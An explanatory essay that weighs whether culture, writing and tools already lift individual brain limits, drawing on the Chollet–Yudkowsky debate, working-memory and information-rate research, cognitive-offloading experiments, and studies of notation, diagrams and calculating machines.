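# Whether culture, writing and tools already let humans escape individual brain limits

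## The objection and the limits of a single brain

Cognitive tools are things outside the brain that store, display or process information for a thinker, such as tally sticks, written numerals, libraries and computers. People inherit these tools as part of cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique improved over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. An engineer designing a bridge relies on things she didn't invent, such as algebra, tables of material strengths, software and a building code.

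Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what this dependence implies. Many people who forecast very powerful AI argue that brains gave humans their position over other animals, so a faster or larger artificial brain might gain a similar position over humans. Critics object that this comparison leaves out tools. If most human capability comes from culture, external memory (information kept outside the brain for later use) and institutions, they argue, the limits of a single brain matter little, and a better artificial brain would gain little.

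### Two versions of the objection

François Chollet, creator of the Keras machine-learning library, published the objection in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each AI system designs a better one until the result far exceeds human intelligence. Chollet's main critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

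Chollet wrote that children who grow up in the wild cannot later acquire language or human behaviour. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. He concluded that surroundings determine how much a brain can achieve, and he saw no sign that even modern surroundings offer more than modern brains can use. In his view, "our environment, not our brain," is the current bottleneck, and improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods.

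Chollet then described brains as modules in a much larger system that includes books, computers, mathematics and the internet. He argued that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than a human, but billions of people working over thousands of years might. A future AI would be one more contributor to that system, so it could not build its own successor alone either. On his account, civilisation has long been improving its own tools at a roughly linear pace, and better brains would join the process without changing that pace. He added that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power.

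The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of its headings is "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They object to diagrams that rank species and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, because nobody has a good definition of intelligence across species, let alone a measure. They focus instead on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that power is what matters for the effects of AI, and that human power has grown enormously while human biology has hardly changed. Knowledge and technology let modern people alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do with much the same brains.

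On this view, AI is another technology that gives power to the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no useful definition of intelligence would rank an AI system above a person who has AI to work with. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they expect the people who use AI to become more capable along with it. If so, they say, keeping control of AI becomes much more tractable.

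They concede that speed is one important limit. In chess, a person teamed with a program can hardly do better than accept the program's moves. But they argue that most work requires neither fast reactions nor long chains of rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the overall system. They therefore expect few real tasks to resemble chess in this way, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

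The concession may be larger than it looks. Speed would matter a good deal in reading a contract or reviewing the research on a disease if a competitor could finish in a minute. It seems irrelevant only because everyone who does such work reads at about the same pace.

### Three claims inside one argument

Both versions of the objection combine claims that need separate evidence. The origin claim is that most human capability comes from culture and tools, and little from the individual brain. The bottleneck claim is that, given today's tools, individual brains no longer limit what humanity can achieve. The no-advantage claim is that AI systems will not greatly outperform people who have good tools, including AI.

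A clerk who multiplies eight-digit numbers with pencil and paper did not invent decimal numerals or long multiplication, and she could not do the job without them, so the origin claim holds for her. The bottleneck claim is false for her, because her output still depends on how quickly she recalls that seven eights are fifty-six and writes the digits down. More paper would not help her, but a quicker clerk would finish more sums. The no-advantage claim is also false once a machine can carry out the same inherited procedure a million times a second. Even if the clerk operated the machine, she would be slower than a machine running on its own, because any sum that waits for her to press a key takes longer.

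Multiplication is an easy case, and it doesn't settle any question about medicine or politics. But it means that someone can accept everything Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor write about where human ability came from and still reject their conclusions about AI.

Their historical evidence has the same gap. Comparing ancient people with modern ones can show how much tools add, because tools have changed while the brain has stayed roughly the same. Measuring what a better brain would add would require comparing people who had the same tools but better or worse brains, and history offers no such comparison.

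Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans far surpassed them. He argued that a mind may need some experience of its surroundings without needing a great deal. He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times faster. The 50 is a guess, but Chollet's position holds only if progress would barely speed up.

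### What a single brain can do

The bottleneck claim is hard to judge without knowing what a brain's limits are. Probably the most familiar limit is working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) drew on many kinds of data to argue for a limit of three to five items. It also noted that George Miller's 1956 figure of about seven was a rough estimate and partly a rhetorical device. The items are chunks, meaning groups that memory treats as single units. The letters F, B and I are three chunks for someone who has never heard of the FBI, but one for someone who has. The limit is on the number of chunks, and learning can fit more information into each.

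A different kind of measurement concerns speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. The method is to ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and to ignore variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

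2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The force of each keystroke does not count because it does not change the text. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking, so the time spent taking in information is separate from the time spent moving. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements. One record holder inspected it for roughly 5.5 seconds, which is 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, and needed only slightly longer for the moves. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities:

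| Activity | Time span | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice-reaction experiments | minutes | about 5 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| Blindfolded speedcubing | 12.78 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
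| Speaking, 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30–50 |

The rate for speaking is three times the rate for listening, even though a listener who follows a speaker takes in whatever the speaker says. Most of the difference comes from how the two rates were calculated. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues got 39 bits per second for speaking by multiplying the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes this method. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, and people talk more slowly in languages with richer syllables, so the product stays near 39. The listening rate of 13 bits per second comes from a recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute at one bit per character. That one-bit estimate leaves out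 everything a fluent person can predict from the preceding text, including its grammar and topic. The syllable method takes much less context into account, so it counts a good deal of what a listener could have guessed as new information.

The tasks also differ. Recognising an object takes half a second and requires no memorisation, while the contestant with the binary digits has to remember them all. Even so, the highest rate in the table is only about ten times the lowest. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, which is 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

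Neuroscientists dispute how widely the 10-bit figure applies. In a published comment, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system (summarised in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body. They therefore don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head, and nobody has measured how fast such a stream might be.

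The low figure is the relevant one for reading, reasoning and choosing. It limits how many choices a person can make, and people make them in sequence. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The figure does not measure the quality of thought, since a grandmaster who picks one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits whether the move is brilliant or poor.

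Reading speed limits how fast a person can draw on what others have written. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, below the traditional estimate of 300. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, a book of 100,000 words takes seven hours. Reading rates match the fastest speech that people can follow, which suggests that language comprehension, as well as eye movement, limits reading speed. Calculated the same way as the typist's rate, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits per second, somewhat below the range in the table.

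The time it takes to train an expert is harder to pin down, because each profession sets its own standard. A physician in the United States typically trains for at least eleven years, with four in college, four in medical school and three or more in residency. Some of that time reflects how the profession organises entry rather than how fast a brain can learn. As a more general bound, Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes. Chollet observed that education takes longer, and researchers' fields get narrower, as scientific knowledge grows. This fits poorly with his view that brains are not the bottleneck, since people who could absorb a field in a week would not need to narrow it.

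People also can't shorten the training by copying what an expert knows. Xie and Alanwar write that two brains share no memory, and that information passes between them only through one person's movements and another's senses. Brain implants may not remove this obstacle for physical skills. In Jiang's example, a pattern of activity recorded from a pianist's cortex would be useful to another person only if it also suited that person's hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, and people build up that fit through practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write purely factual knowledge into a brain. No current technique can, so new physicians learn what their predecessors knew by reading, listening and practising.

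## What notes and reminders do for memory and what they leave unchanged

Cognitive offloading means using physical action or an external aid to reduce the mental work a task needs, such as writing a shopping list or setting a phone alarm. Aids this simple suit experiments because researchers can hand them out and take them away within an hour. Researchers can also compare how the same aid affects people with better and worse memories, which they could not do from history.

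### From the note to its use

Suppose a patient has to phone a clinic on Thursday for a test result and makes a note of it. The note helps only if the patient gets through five steps:

| Step | What the aid contributes | What the patient's brain still does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to offload | Nothing | Judges whether memory might fail and whether a note is worth the trouble |
| Writing to the store | Keeps the record | Takes in the information and puts it into words |
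| Remembering that the store exists | Nothing if it is a notebook; an alarm does this step | Thinks of looking at the right time |
| Finding the item | Keeps it in one place; software can search for it | Knows roughly where it is, or what to search for |
| Reading it back | Displays it | Reads it, understands it and holds it in working memory while acting |

Notes and reminders take over storage completely, but how much they help with the other steps of remembering depends on the kind of aid. An alarm set for a patient's Thursday clinic appointment rings even if the patient has forgotten the appointment. A search box can find one note among thousands if the patient can think of a word in it. But someone still has to decide that an ordinary note is worth making, and someone has to read it and act on it.

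People decide whether to set a reminder largely by how confident they are in their memory. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reviews experiments in which people set more reminders when they trusted their memory less, even when their confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered.

Brain imaging also provides some evidence on the third step. *Individual differences in prospective and retrospective memory offloading* (Richmond, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 experiment that compared brain activity with and without reminders. Reminders reduced the response in regions linked to remembering what to do, but not in regions linked to remembering that something is due.

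Finding a stored item also takes some knowledge. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) cites an older argument that people can use an external store well only if they know how it is organised.

*Shifting reliance between the internal and external world*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that people usually look up information in small amounts, just as they need it, and do not fill their visual working memory. They hold more in mind when looking takes more effort. A list on the desk therefore lets someone work through ten items one at a time, but not think about all ten at once.

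### Two laboratory tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London, published the circle task in 2015. Six numbered yellow circles appear in a box on a screen, and the participant drags them to the bottom edge in numerical order. When the 1 leaves the box, a 7 takes its place, and so on. Some new circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds before they fade to yellow. When the turn of one of these circles comes, the participant should drag it to the left, top or right edge, depending on the colour it was.

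The task tests prospective memory, which is memory for things to do later. Without an aid, the participant has to remember, while dragging circles 2 to 6, that the 7 goes left. With reminders, the participant moves the 7 next to the left edge as soon as it appears, so its position later shows where it should go. Ngai and Gilbert compare this to leaving an object by the front door so as not to forget it.

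The letter task tests retrospective memory, or memory for past information. Participants see and hear a string of letters, one at a time, and then try to type them in order. In Richmond and colleagues' version, the strings were two, four, six or eight letters long, with a new letter every 1.5 seconds. With the aid, participants typed each letter as it arrived and could see what they had typed when they answered.

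In some versions of the circle task, a correct move from memory earns 10 points and a correct move with reminders earns fewer. A participant who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders should therefore choose reminders whenever they earn more than 6 points per correct move. People consistently choose reminders more often than would maximize their points. Ngai and Gilbert tested a remedy in experiments with 164 and 416 people. Participants predicted their own score on five practice trials and then learned their actual score, and their later choices moved closer to the best strategy. Making predictions without getting feedback did not help.

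### How much aids help, and whom

Reminders can cut errors in such tasks by a factor of ten or more. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2026) pooled the experiments on memory aids in two meta-analyses and found that people gain more when they must use the aid than when they may choose. The measured gain is also larger when the same people work with and without the aid than when researchers compare separate groups.

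Burnett and Richmond also analyzed the spread of scores, rather than the average, and found that aids narrow the differences between people. The narrowing was greater for adults than for children, for required aids than for optional ones, and for prospective than for retrospective memory. They did not preregister their analysis plan, which gave them more freedom in choosing what to compare.

Part of the narrowing probably occurs because the aid brings nearly everyone close to a perfect score, which leaves little room for scores to differ. This makes the finding useful for designing a medication reminder, but weak evidence about harder work in which nobody comes near a perfect score.

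Richmond and colleagues examined whether people with less working memory gain the most from the aid. They measured working memory with tasks that mix remembering and thinking, such as holding letters in mind while solving simple sums, and compared 68 students in the top third with 70 in the bottom third. When the students had to use the aid, the gap between the groups shrank in the circle task with three, five or seven special circles to remember, and in the letter task with two, four or six letters. With eight letters, the aid helped both groups a great deal, but the gap did not shrink significantly.

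The eight-letter result may come from having to type the letters. A new letter arrives every second and a half, so a student who falls behind has to hold the missed letters in working memory while typing. Richmond and colleagues did not test this explanation. The low-capacity group's larger gains also call for some caution, because a student who scores 95% without the aid can gain at most five percentage points from it.

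Earlier studies had disagreed. In 2022, Hunter Ball and colleagues found that required reminders eliminated the gap in the circle task. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, found that notes improved performance in the letter task, but people with less capacity did not gain more than others. Richmond and colleagues made the two tasks more alike by giving feedback in both and having every student work without the aid and then with it before choosing whether to use it. Even then, students with less capacity chose the aid no more often than the others, although they had more to gain from it.

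Their way of selecting participants could make the aid look better than it is. They collected complete data from 363 students but analysed only 208. Most of the 155 exclusions dealt with carelessness or dishonesty: 60 students failed more than half of the attention checks, 36 admitted cheating, and 25 said that the researchers should not use their data. The team also removed 23 students because they did worse with the aid than without it in at least one task. The rule was part of the plan they had registered in advance, and it has a rationale, since someone who does worse with the answers on the screen may not be trying. But it removes people on the basis of the very quantity that the study measures:

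benefit = score with the aid − score without the aid

Suppose an aid does nothing, and chance alone changes five people's scores by −10, −5, 0, +5 and +10 points. The average change is zero, but if a researcher drops the two people who got worse, the average for the other three is +5 and the aid seems to work.

The rule probably inflated the average gain only modestly in the real study, because it removed 23 students and kept 208. If the 208 had gained 30 points on average and the 23 had lost 10 (both figures are invented), putting the 23 back would lower the average gain to 26. The rule matters more for estimating how often aids hinder people, because it removes those who did worse with them. A similar rule in Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment removed only one of 189 people, but they removed another 11 whose accuracy with reminders was below 70%.

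Both tasks require little besides storage, so a storage aid can meet most of their demands. Planning a route requires more. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people looked for the shortest route between places on a map, visiting some of them in a set order. Some people could mark the map with a pen while they planned. On difficult maps the pen improved their routes, and it also changed which ability mattered. Route quality correlated with spatial working memory when people had no pen and with visual search skill when they had one, so the pen relieved one limit of the brain but left performance dependent on another.

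### What people forget once they have saved it

People who expect to have a record put less effort into learning what is in it. Magen and Tomer-Offen measured the effect in two experiments with 40 students each, one over video calls and one in a laboratory. The students typed out two lists of 20 words, then used them to answer a memory test and scored almost perfectly. The third list had 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit. The experimenters warned half the students that they would not have this list at the test, and the other half found out only when the test began.

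The students who had received the warning recalled far more. The difference was 2.28 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.44 in the other, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. In a recognition test in the first experiment, the warned students correctly identified 85% of the words they had seen, compared with 68% for the other students, and wrongly accepted 11% of new words, compared with 20%.

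The students who had counted on the list also remembered less about how the words were grouped. They recalled words from fewer of the eight categories and were less likely to name words from one category in a row. Magen and Tomer-Offen argue that this could make external stores harder to use even when they are available, since people find saved things more easily if they roughly remember what kinds of things they saved. Xinyi Lu and colleagues had earlier found that memory for categories survived offloading, but they used 10 to 15 words on a single theme, so the outcome may depend on how complicated the material is.

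The comparison group knew they had to memorise the list, so the difference measures the learning that people skip when they see no need for it. It is not evidence that writing things down harms the brain. Goldberg and Magen (2026), in *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing in children*, support this reading with a study of 40 adults and 40 children aged 10 and 11. In both age groups, participants who expected to have their written list reported using fewer memory strategies, and they recalled fewer words when the list was missing. With the list, the children performed as well as the adults.

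Trying to learn the material can reduce the memory loss from offloading, but not always. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied a pattern from a model that they could reopen at will, though for some a lockout delayed each new look. In the first experiment, people without the lockout opened the model 3.6 times per pattern and finished in 49 seconds, compared with 2.3 times and 55 seconds for people with it. They also remembered the patterns slightly less accurately in a surprise test afterwards. In the second experiment, participants knew about the test, but those who offloaded more still remembered less. In the third, the experimenters forced some people to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the memory loss.

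Saving a file can also help people remember new information. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had students study a file of words (File A), then either save it or close it without saving before they studied File B. Students remembered more of File B when they had saved File A, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. The benefit disappeared when the researchers told students that the saved file might not be there later. People probably stop rehearsing what they have safely saved, so the old words interfere less with the new ones. In a later experiment by Yannick Runge and colleagues, saving a list also improved people's performance on arithmetic problems that rely on working memory.

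Not every way of saving information brings this benefit. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 892 students in all, who took screenshots of some artworks or only looked at them. Taking screenshots clearly impaired memory for the art, and it did not consistently improve arithmetic or memory for later pictures. But most of the experiments did not ask students to memorise anything, so the screenshots may have relieved them of very little mental work.

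The best-known claim about digital memory is the "Google effect", from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). The paper reported that people who expect to have access to information later remember it less well but remember better where to find it. It also reported that difficult questions make people think of computers. After questions they could not answer, participants took 712 milliseconds to name the ink colour of computer-related words and 591 milliseconds for other words, as if the computer words had distracted them.

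The colour-naming result has not replicated well. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated that experiment for a 2018 replication project, and FORRT's replication database entry, *Google Effects on Memory*, lists the attempt as a failure. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, also found no convincing support for it. The memory result has replicated better. In two experiments, reported in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people again remembered saved information less well, but only when they believed the computer would save it reliably. This fits the experiments with missing lists, in which people also learned less because they trusted the record.

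### Skills that people hand over to AI

A chatbot can reason for people as well as store information for them, so those who rely on one may miss out on practice in reasoning as well as facts. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, summarises a review by Trent Cash and colleagues that separates skills, which people build through practice, from basic abilities such as attention and working memory. Cash and colleagues argue that handing a task over to AI almost certainly weakens the skill it uses, because skills decay without practice.

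Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had high school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Students who had practised with the hint-giving version did as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

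Two other experiments in Dolan's account had similar results. André Barcaui found that college students who had researched a presentation with a chatbot remembered significantly less about the topic 45 days later than students who had studied in traditional ways. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun gave people the same facts either as a chatbot's summary or as web search results. Those who read the summary put in less effort and then wrote shorter, less original advice on the topic.

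All these people were still learning, so the experiments show skills and knowledge they failed to build. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for lost skill among experienced doctors. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In those done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups or a heavier workload may account for some of the fall.

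How long such losses last is uncertain. Florean and colleagues call worries about the long-term harm of offloading "currently mainly speculative". The Polish study covers only a few months and does not show whether the doctors would recover their old detection rate after working without the system for a while.

### Whether any aid enlarges working memory

Dolan says that Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities to be much more stable than skills. Practicing a particular task generally does not enlarge working memory much, and giving up a task such as long division probably does not shrink it.

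None of the aids in these experiments has been shown to enlarge people's memory capacity. To show that, researchers would have to measure capacity, let people use an aid for some time, and then measure it again without the aid. Richmond and colleagues measured capacity only to compare students with one another. The experiments on saving come closest, since people did better on a new task after saving an old list, but the simplest explanation is that saving the list freed the capacity it had taken up.

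Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, also treat offloading as a way to reduce the load on working memory without changing its limits. Their example is a student new to algebra who has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. They count nine elements in the equation and two more in the instruction, not including the rules of algebra. Working on paper saves the student from having to remember the symbols, but each valid step still requires considering several of them together with a rule. An experienced mathematician recognises the whole problem as a single familiar chunk and has working memory left to think about the next step. That advantage comes from practice, and a student who leaves the algebra to a chatbot gets less practice.

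## How notation, diagrams and calculating machines change the work a mind must do

Writing (a + b)/c = d on paper stores the equation. Rewriting it as a = cd − b lets anyone who knows b, c and d find a with one multiplication and one subtraction. If c is not zero, the two versions contain the same information, but the second takes less thought to use.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person can infer everything in each from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. A shopping list only has to preserve information, but a good notation, meaning a system of written symbols with rules for manipulating them, also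 makes some inferences easier.

### One multiplication done three ways

A person who multiplies 47 by 68 without writing anything down can split both numbers into tens and units:

| Step | Result | Numbers held in mind afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 60 | 2,400 | 47, 68, 2,400 |
| 40 × 8 | 320 | 47, 68, 2,400, 320 |
| Add | 2,720 | 47, 68, 2,720 |
| 7 × 60 | 420 | 47, 68, 2,720, 420 |
| Add | 3,140 | 47, 68, 3,140 |
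| 7 × 8 | 56 | 3,140, 56 |
| Add | 3,196 | 3,196 |

This takes seven steps and requires holding up to four numbers in mind, as well as remembering which products are left to calculate. That is close to the limit of working memory, so many people will forget a number.

On paper, with Arabic numerals (the digits 0 to 9), the same person first works out 7 × 8 = 56, writes the 6 and holds the 5 in mind. They then work out 4 × 8 = 32, briefly hold both 32 and 5, and write the sum, 37. The first row is now 376, and they have nothing left to remember. They multiply by the 6 in 68 the same way, starting one column further left, and get 282. Adding the two rows takes four columns and one carried digit. The whole calculation takes ten steps: four products, two additions of a carried digit and four column additions. That is more steps than before, but each is smaller, and the person never holds more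 than two numbers in mind.

ThatsMaths' *Cumbersome Calculations in Ancient Rome* (2019) describes a method for multiplying Roman numerals by multiplying every letter of one number by every letter of the other. Multiplying 47 (XXXXVII) by 68 (LXVIII) this way takes 7 × 6 = 42 products, which come to 46 letters. The person then trades five I's for a V, pairs of V's for X's and so on, in six rounds, and ends with MMMCLXXXXVI, usually written MMMCXCVI. None of the 48 steps is hard, and the person again holds no more than two numbers in mind at once. This calculation even requires fewer memorised facts than Arabic numerals do, because it uses only five different products that go beyond multiplying by one, such as X × L = D, while a user of Arabic numerals has to learn 36 products of the digits from 2 to 9.

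The Romans probably didn't calculate this way. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* states that nobody did arithmetic with Roman numerals. People moved counters on a board marked with lines for units, tens and hundreds, using methods much like modern ones, and wrote the result in numerals. The 48 steps therefore overstate what Europeans gained by changing their numerals. According to *How did the Romans Calculate?*, from the Canadian mathematics institute PIMS, the board survived until at least the 16th century, and some people used it alongside the new digits. Paper has a clear advantage in that it keeps the intermediate results, so a person can look for a mistake without starting again.

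### What each numeral system leaves to the mind

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain why Arabic numerals suit written multiplication. An Arabic digit gives its value by its shape and its power of ten by its position, so the middle 4 in 447 means 4 × 10<sup>1</sup>. The ancient Greeks used a separate letter for each multiple, such as μ for 40 and ξ for 60. The shape of μ doesn't separate the four from the tens, so the reader has to do that mentally.

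Zhang and Norman divide the multiplication of two such terms into five steps and ask whether the information for each is on the page or in the mind. For the 4 in 47 and the 6 in 68, the steps are:

| Step | Result | Arabic | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the powers of ten | 1 and 1 | Page | Mind |
| Add the powers | 2 | Page | Mind |
| Find the digit values | 4 and 6 | Mind | Mind |
| Multiply the values | 24 | Mind | Mind |
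| Attach the power | 2,400 | Page | Mind |

They reached this result by analysing the numerals and did not time anyone doing sums. Steps on the page also take effort, since someone has to look at the right column and write in it.

Other numeral systems require different mental work. The Egyptians wrote 40 as four copies of the sign for ten, so a reader had to know that sign but could see the four without having learned a digit for it. A larger base makes numerals shorter but multiplication tables longer. The Babylonians used base 60, where memorizing the products of the numbers from 2 to 59 would mean learning 1,711 products, compared with 36 in base 10.

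### When a diagram saves search

Larkin and Simon made a similar analysis of a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and several ropes. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. They wrote the problem as a list of short statements, such as which rope passes over which pulley, and worked out how many statements a simple solver would have to examine. The solver needed seven inferences and examined 138 items. The last inference alone required examining 31 of them, because the solver had to confirm that no other rope held up the second weight.

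They then sorted the same facts by location, as a diagram does. From each place, the solver had at most two neighbouring places to check, so it hardly had to search. It still needed seven inferences to find that the second weight is five times the first. In a geometry problem, the proof likewise took four inferences with or without the diagram. There the diagram mainly made recognition easier. A line crossing two parallel lines creates eight angles that the text never mentions, and people see them in a drawing almost without effort.

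The figure of 138 is for a solver that rereads its list in a fixed order. A person who remembered a few of the statements would search less, so the real saving is probably smaller.

A diagram reduces search only if it groups the facts that the solver will use together. Physicists draw each object separately with all the forces acting on it, because the equation for its motion needs exactly those forces. Larkin and Simon note that novices often draw a force on the wrong object, which breaks up the grouping. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest this is because students who have not learned to make physical inferences from a drawing get little from it.

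### Turning shapes on a screen and beads in the mind

People can also simplify a problem by moving objects. In the video game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen, and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that players turned shapes with four orientations more than 1.5 times on average, which is the number of turns they would need if they decided where each shape goes before turning it. Kirsh and Maglio called the extra turns epistemic actions, which are physical actions taken mainly to reduce the memory, steps or errors involved in thinking.

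A player could make an extra 90-degree turn of a shape on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the turn took 800 to 1,200. Their estimate comes from a pilot test with three players. It measured the whole response, including looking at two shapes and pressing a button, so the imagined turn alone was probably faster.

Kirsh and Maglio believed that better players rely on such actions more. In Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, people learning the game undid a larger share of their moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) found otherwise in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, which studied 59 tournament players with top qualifying scores from 867 to 236,305. By their loosest measure, which counted any shape that a player moved both left and right, extra moves increased with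 skill among the weaker players but were much rarer among the best. They judged that the learners in the earlier work had only reached the level of these weaker players.

Neither team could observe why a player made a move, and some of the extra moves were slips or changes of plan. Shapes also fall faster as the score rises, which may leave experts less time to experiment. Still, Destefano and colleagues had expected the decline, because practice speeds up mental processing and makes the physical shortcut less worthwhile. If they are right, the shortcut helps players most while they are unskilled.

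An abacus shows each digit of a number as beads on one column. After long practice, some users can calculate without the physical tool by picturing the beads and moving them in imagination. Experts in this technique, called mental abacus, calculate very quickly. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned it. Their results suggest that the children held the picture in visual working memory as a series of separate columns.

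People who calculate with an imagined abacus can apparently picture only three or four of its columns at a time, according to earlier research cited in *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2017). This matches the usual limit on how many objects people can hold in visual memory. The answer to 47 × 68 fills four columns, so it is about as large a number as they can picture. The technique packs more arithmetic into each remembered object without increasing the number of objects they can remember.

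In a three-year randomised trial, children who started with more visual working memory gained more from learning mental abacus. Barner and colleagues describe the trial, which involved 190 children in Gujarat, India, aged five to seven at the start. Those who practised mental abacus for three hours a week did better on several mathematics tests than those who spent the time on ordinary mathematics. However, The Psychologist reported that children who began with weak spatial and working memory did not get the exceptional benefits. In a later one-year trial in a US school, mental abacus replaced three of five weekly mathematics lessons. It gave no significant advantage in calculation or spatial working memory, and the first-graders struggled to learn it.

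### When a machine carries out the whole operation

A calculator removes every intermediate step. To multiply 47 by 68, a person presses six keys and reads the answer. The person still has to know that this is the right multiplication, type it correctly and notice an absurd result. Someone who knows that 50 × 70 is 3,500 will see that 31,960 is wrong. Computer algebra software, which manipulates symbols as well as numbers, can turn (a + b)/c = d into a = cd − b. The user still has to decide to solve for a and know what the letters stand for.

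Calculating machines change which part of a job limits its speed. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes setting up a problem, 45 minutes calculating and 5 minutes interpreting the result. An instant calculator cuts the hour to 15 minutes. Doing the setup and interpretation twice as fast would have saved an eighth of the original hour, but it saves half of the time that remains. The person's speed determines more of the total as the machine's part shrinks, so the power of calculating machines doesn't show that individual brains have stopped being a bottleneck.

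Proof checkers show the same division of labour in advanced mathematics. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for a computer check of one of his theorems, which he was not entirely sure about. Johan Commelin, who took up the challenge, thought it could take a year or more (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can check, and finished in July 2022, 19 months after the challenge, according to a timeline by Commelin (2023). The kernel checks each step automatically, but people first had to write the definitions and the argument in Lean.

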